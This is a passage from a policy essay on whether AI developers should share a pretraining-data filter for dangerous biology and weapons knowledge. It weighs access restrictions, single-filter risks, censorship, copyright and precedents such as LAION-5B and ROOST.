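Before publishing their test, Li, Pan and colleagues asked specialists to flag sensitive questions, had two more specialists review every question on biology and chemistry, and took legal advice on US export controls. They withheld 122 biology questions. Two models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after the researchers tried to erase the dangerous knowledge. An organisation could therefore publish a useful test of its filter while keeping the most sensitive questions private.

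Li, Pan and colleagues were more cautious about biology than about computer security because, they explain, most of the specialists' concerns were about biology and chemistry. They printed the search terms they used to collect hacking texts and the full instructions they gave a language model for choosing among the results. O'Brien and colleagues report that Li's team did not share its biology blocklist or reveal which paper each biology question came from.

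Researchers who want the biology papers have to register with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that worked on the test. The form asks for the names and affiliations of the applicant and any collaborators, and applicants agree not to share the papers without permission. SecureBio tells them to email if the papers haven't arrived within 24 hours, so any vetting must be quick. The papers are also available on request through Hugging Face, where the Center for AI Safety's *WMDP Benchmark* page lists 565 downloads. Registration leaves a record of who has the papers, but it relies on all of those people keeping their promise not to share them.

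O'Brien and colleagues were more open. They published their filtering code, the prompts they used to build the blocklist, and a random sample of 100 of its terms, but not the removed text. In a blog post, they explain that they could be "relatively transparent" because the knowledge they filtered was only a proxy for dangerous knowledge. That reason would not apply to a filter for dangerous knowledge itself.

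Stricter vetting is possible. Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, a form for scientists who want to use restricted keywords or sequences on its biology platform, says approval may take up to 30 days. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organisations wider use of its models if they describe themselves and their planned work. Both organisations can withdraw access to their services, but nobody can reliably take back a list of labels once a developer has downloaded it.

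Restricted access also conflicts with open development. Donaghy and colleagues published all of their training data. If they had used restricted labels to filter DCLM, anyone could have worked out most of the labels by comparing the published data with the original DCLM. To prevent this, the restrictions would have to forbid developers from publishing their training data, which would exclude some of the developers most likely to want a shared filter.

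The operator of a central scoring service could instead keep the classifier on its own servers and notice if a customer submitted only virology papers. But developers would have to show the operator their private text, and many would refuse.

### Depending on one filter

Suppose that ten developers each use a filter that misses 5% of dangerous documents and wrongly deletes 1% of harmless ones. If they share a filter, 5% of the dangerous documents end up in all ten models' training data, and the same 1% of harmless documents end up in none. If they use ten filters whose mistakes are unrelated, the share of dangerous documents that reach at least one model is

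1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%,

while almost every harmless document also reaches at least one.

An attacker can choose whichever open-weight model has the most relevant knowledge, so on these assumptions sharing a filter is safer. This advantage disappears if even one equally capable model was trained on unfiltered data. Sharing is worse for everyone else, because a paper on hepatitis B that the filter deletes by mistake is missing from the training data of all ten models. In practice the difference would be smaller, since filters trained on similar examples make many of the same mistakes.

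*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that developers may discover bad filtering only at the end of a long training run and have to start again. With a shared filter, several developers could have to restart at once. The operator could correct a file of labels within a day, but models already trained would keep the effects of the mistake.

A filter's operator might also remove content on purpose. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that methods for making models safe can equally be used for censorship. They consider filtering the training data the most thorough method, because a model can't repeat what it never learned unless someone supplies the information later. They also consider it the hardest to misuse, because a censor needs a lot of computing power and control over the whole training process.

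A shared crawl would remove much of that difficulty. Its operator could delete a subject from many companies' models without access to any of their computers. Scoring a cleaned pool of 24 trillion tokens would cost only about $43,000. A government that wanted a subject removed could pressure one organisation instead of dozens of developers.

Ball and Hackemann cite evidence that something similar already happens by accident. Researchers have found that Western models give censored answers when prompted in Simplified Chinese, which Ball and Hackemann attribute to the Chinese government's influence on the text available in that language. The comparison is imperfect because it involves a whole country's web rather than deletions from one dataset, but it suggests that models can reflect omissions in their training data that their developers never chose.

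The best reply to this worry is that people can inspect a public filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier could measure how Google's list of obscenities affected text about women because the list was public. By their account, few developers now disclose enough about their filters for outsiders to do the same. One participant in the discussion of O'Brien's post suggested that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, could plausibly be accused of advertising data filtering to improve its safety image, since its own test results looked weak.

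But anyone inspecting a weapons filter needs to see what it removes, which is the information the operator has reason to hide. A secret list of dangerous biology could also contain a few politically inconvenient documents, and users would have no way to know. Ball and Hackemann suggest giving independent auditors access to details that companies don't publish. Auditors of a shared filter could see the full list, while the public would see only the written criteria and the number of documents removed on each subject. Developers could also test whether models trained on the filtered crawl know less about political or historical subjects. Ball and Hackemann call for broader tests of this kind, because most existing ones cover a narrow range of countries or topics.

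They also want people to have several models to choose from, since no single model is likely to be neutral. The same reasoning favours several filters. Three organisations could each publish labels for the same crawl, and a developer could remove the documents that all three flagged, or those that any of them flagged. At $43,000 per scoring run, the computing would cost about $130,000, and testing all three filters properly would cost several times more. But a developer with several filters could ignore one it distrusted, which is much harder when the flagged documents have already been removed from the crawl.

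### Copyright and removal requests

Anyone who republishes a filtered crawl also republishes other people's articles. PPC Land reports that the New York Times asked Common Crawl in July 2023 to remove its articles, and that The Atlantic's investigation later found many still in the archive. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers, made a similar request in July 2024. That December, Common Crawl's lawyer told the alliance that about half of the material had been removed, but the archive's logs show no changes to its content files since 2016. Common Crawl says it leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools.

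A new publisher could choose a format that makes deletion easier, but people who had already downloaded the text would keep their copies. The publisher would also need staff to answer removal requests. Each removal would make the weapons-related deletions slightly harder to pick out, because the filtered copy would also be missing, for example, a newspaper's articles.

The legal risk is hard to judge. In November 2024, a US federal court dismissed a suit by the news publisher Raw Story against OpenAI over articles in its training data. The court found that Raw Story lacked standing because it had not shown the kind of injury needed to bring the case. The court did not decide whether republishing whole articles in a dataset infringes copyright.

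Sharing labels, a classifier or a blocklist avoids most of this problem, because none of them has to contain the articles. But labels identify particular pages, and a virologist might object to finding a published paper on a list of weapons-related documents. The export rules that Li, Pan and colleagues checked could also matter, especially for a list that specialists had ranked by danger.

### Child-abuse images and LAION-5B

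Competing companies already share lists of fingerprints of known child-abuse images. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children maintains such a list, and companies including Google, Meta and Microsoft use lists like it to check what people upload. Programs such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA compute fingerprints that still match after someone resizes or slightly edits an image. The companies rely on these lists even though the public can't inspect them, which suggests that restricted access could also work for a list of dangerous text.

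Organisations have used these lists to clean LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion image links with captions that the German nonprofit LAION built from Common Crawl and published in 2022. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that more than 1,000 of the links led to confirmed child-abuse images. They chose which links to check using scores that LAION had published to help people avoid unsafe images. Someone looking for abuse images could have used the scores in the same way.

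LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It had removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada, along with tens of millions of other links. LAION argued that people could safely compare the two versions and delete the missing links from their own copies, because almost all of the differences had nothing to do with abuse.

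This method would work less well for text, because an attacker can get the full text of every missing page from Common Crawl and have a language model sort through it. Reading ten million pages of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $1,000 at 10 cents per million tokens. The extra deletions would be convincing only if they looked like weapons research, so the organisation would have to delete harmless virology on purpose.

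The comparison with child-abuse images fails in other ways too:

- The images are illegal almost everywhere, so companies don't need to agree on whether to keep them. Most dual-use text is legal, and scientists need it.
- A fingerprint doesn't lead to the image, because no public archive holds the images for people to check. Common Crawl does hold the text.
- Removing a known image removes that record of a child's abuse. Removing a known paper leaves its facts in every review article and textbook that repeats them.

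Fingerprints would work for a small number of documents that specialists agreed were exceptionally dangerous, such as a particular protocol copied from site to site. They could not replace a classifier that covers a whole subject.

### ROOST

A coalition of technology companies and foundations launched ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) in Paris in February 2025. Common Crawl welcomed it as a project with similar aims but did not announce a joint filter for training data. It cited research showing that language models give more unsafe answers in languages other than English, and hoped that ROOST would make safety tools available in more settings.

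ROOST could still be a good host for a shared classifier, and Common Crawl could host the labels it produced. Its commitment to open access would suit a filter like O'Brien and colleagues', which targets proxy knowledge and whose method is already public. A list of the most dangerous documents would need an organisation willing to refuse some requests for access.
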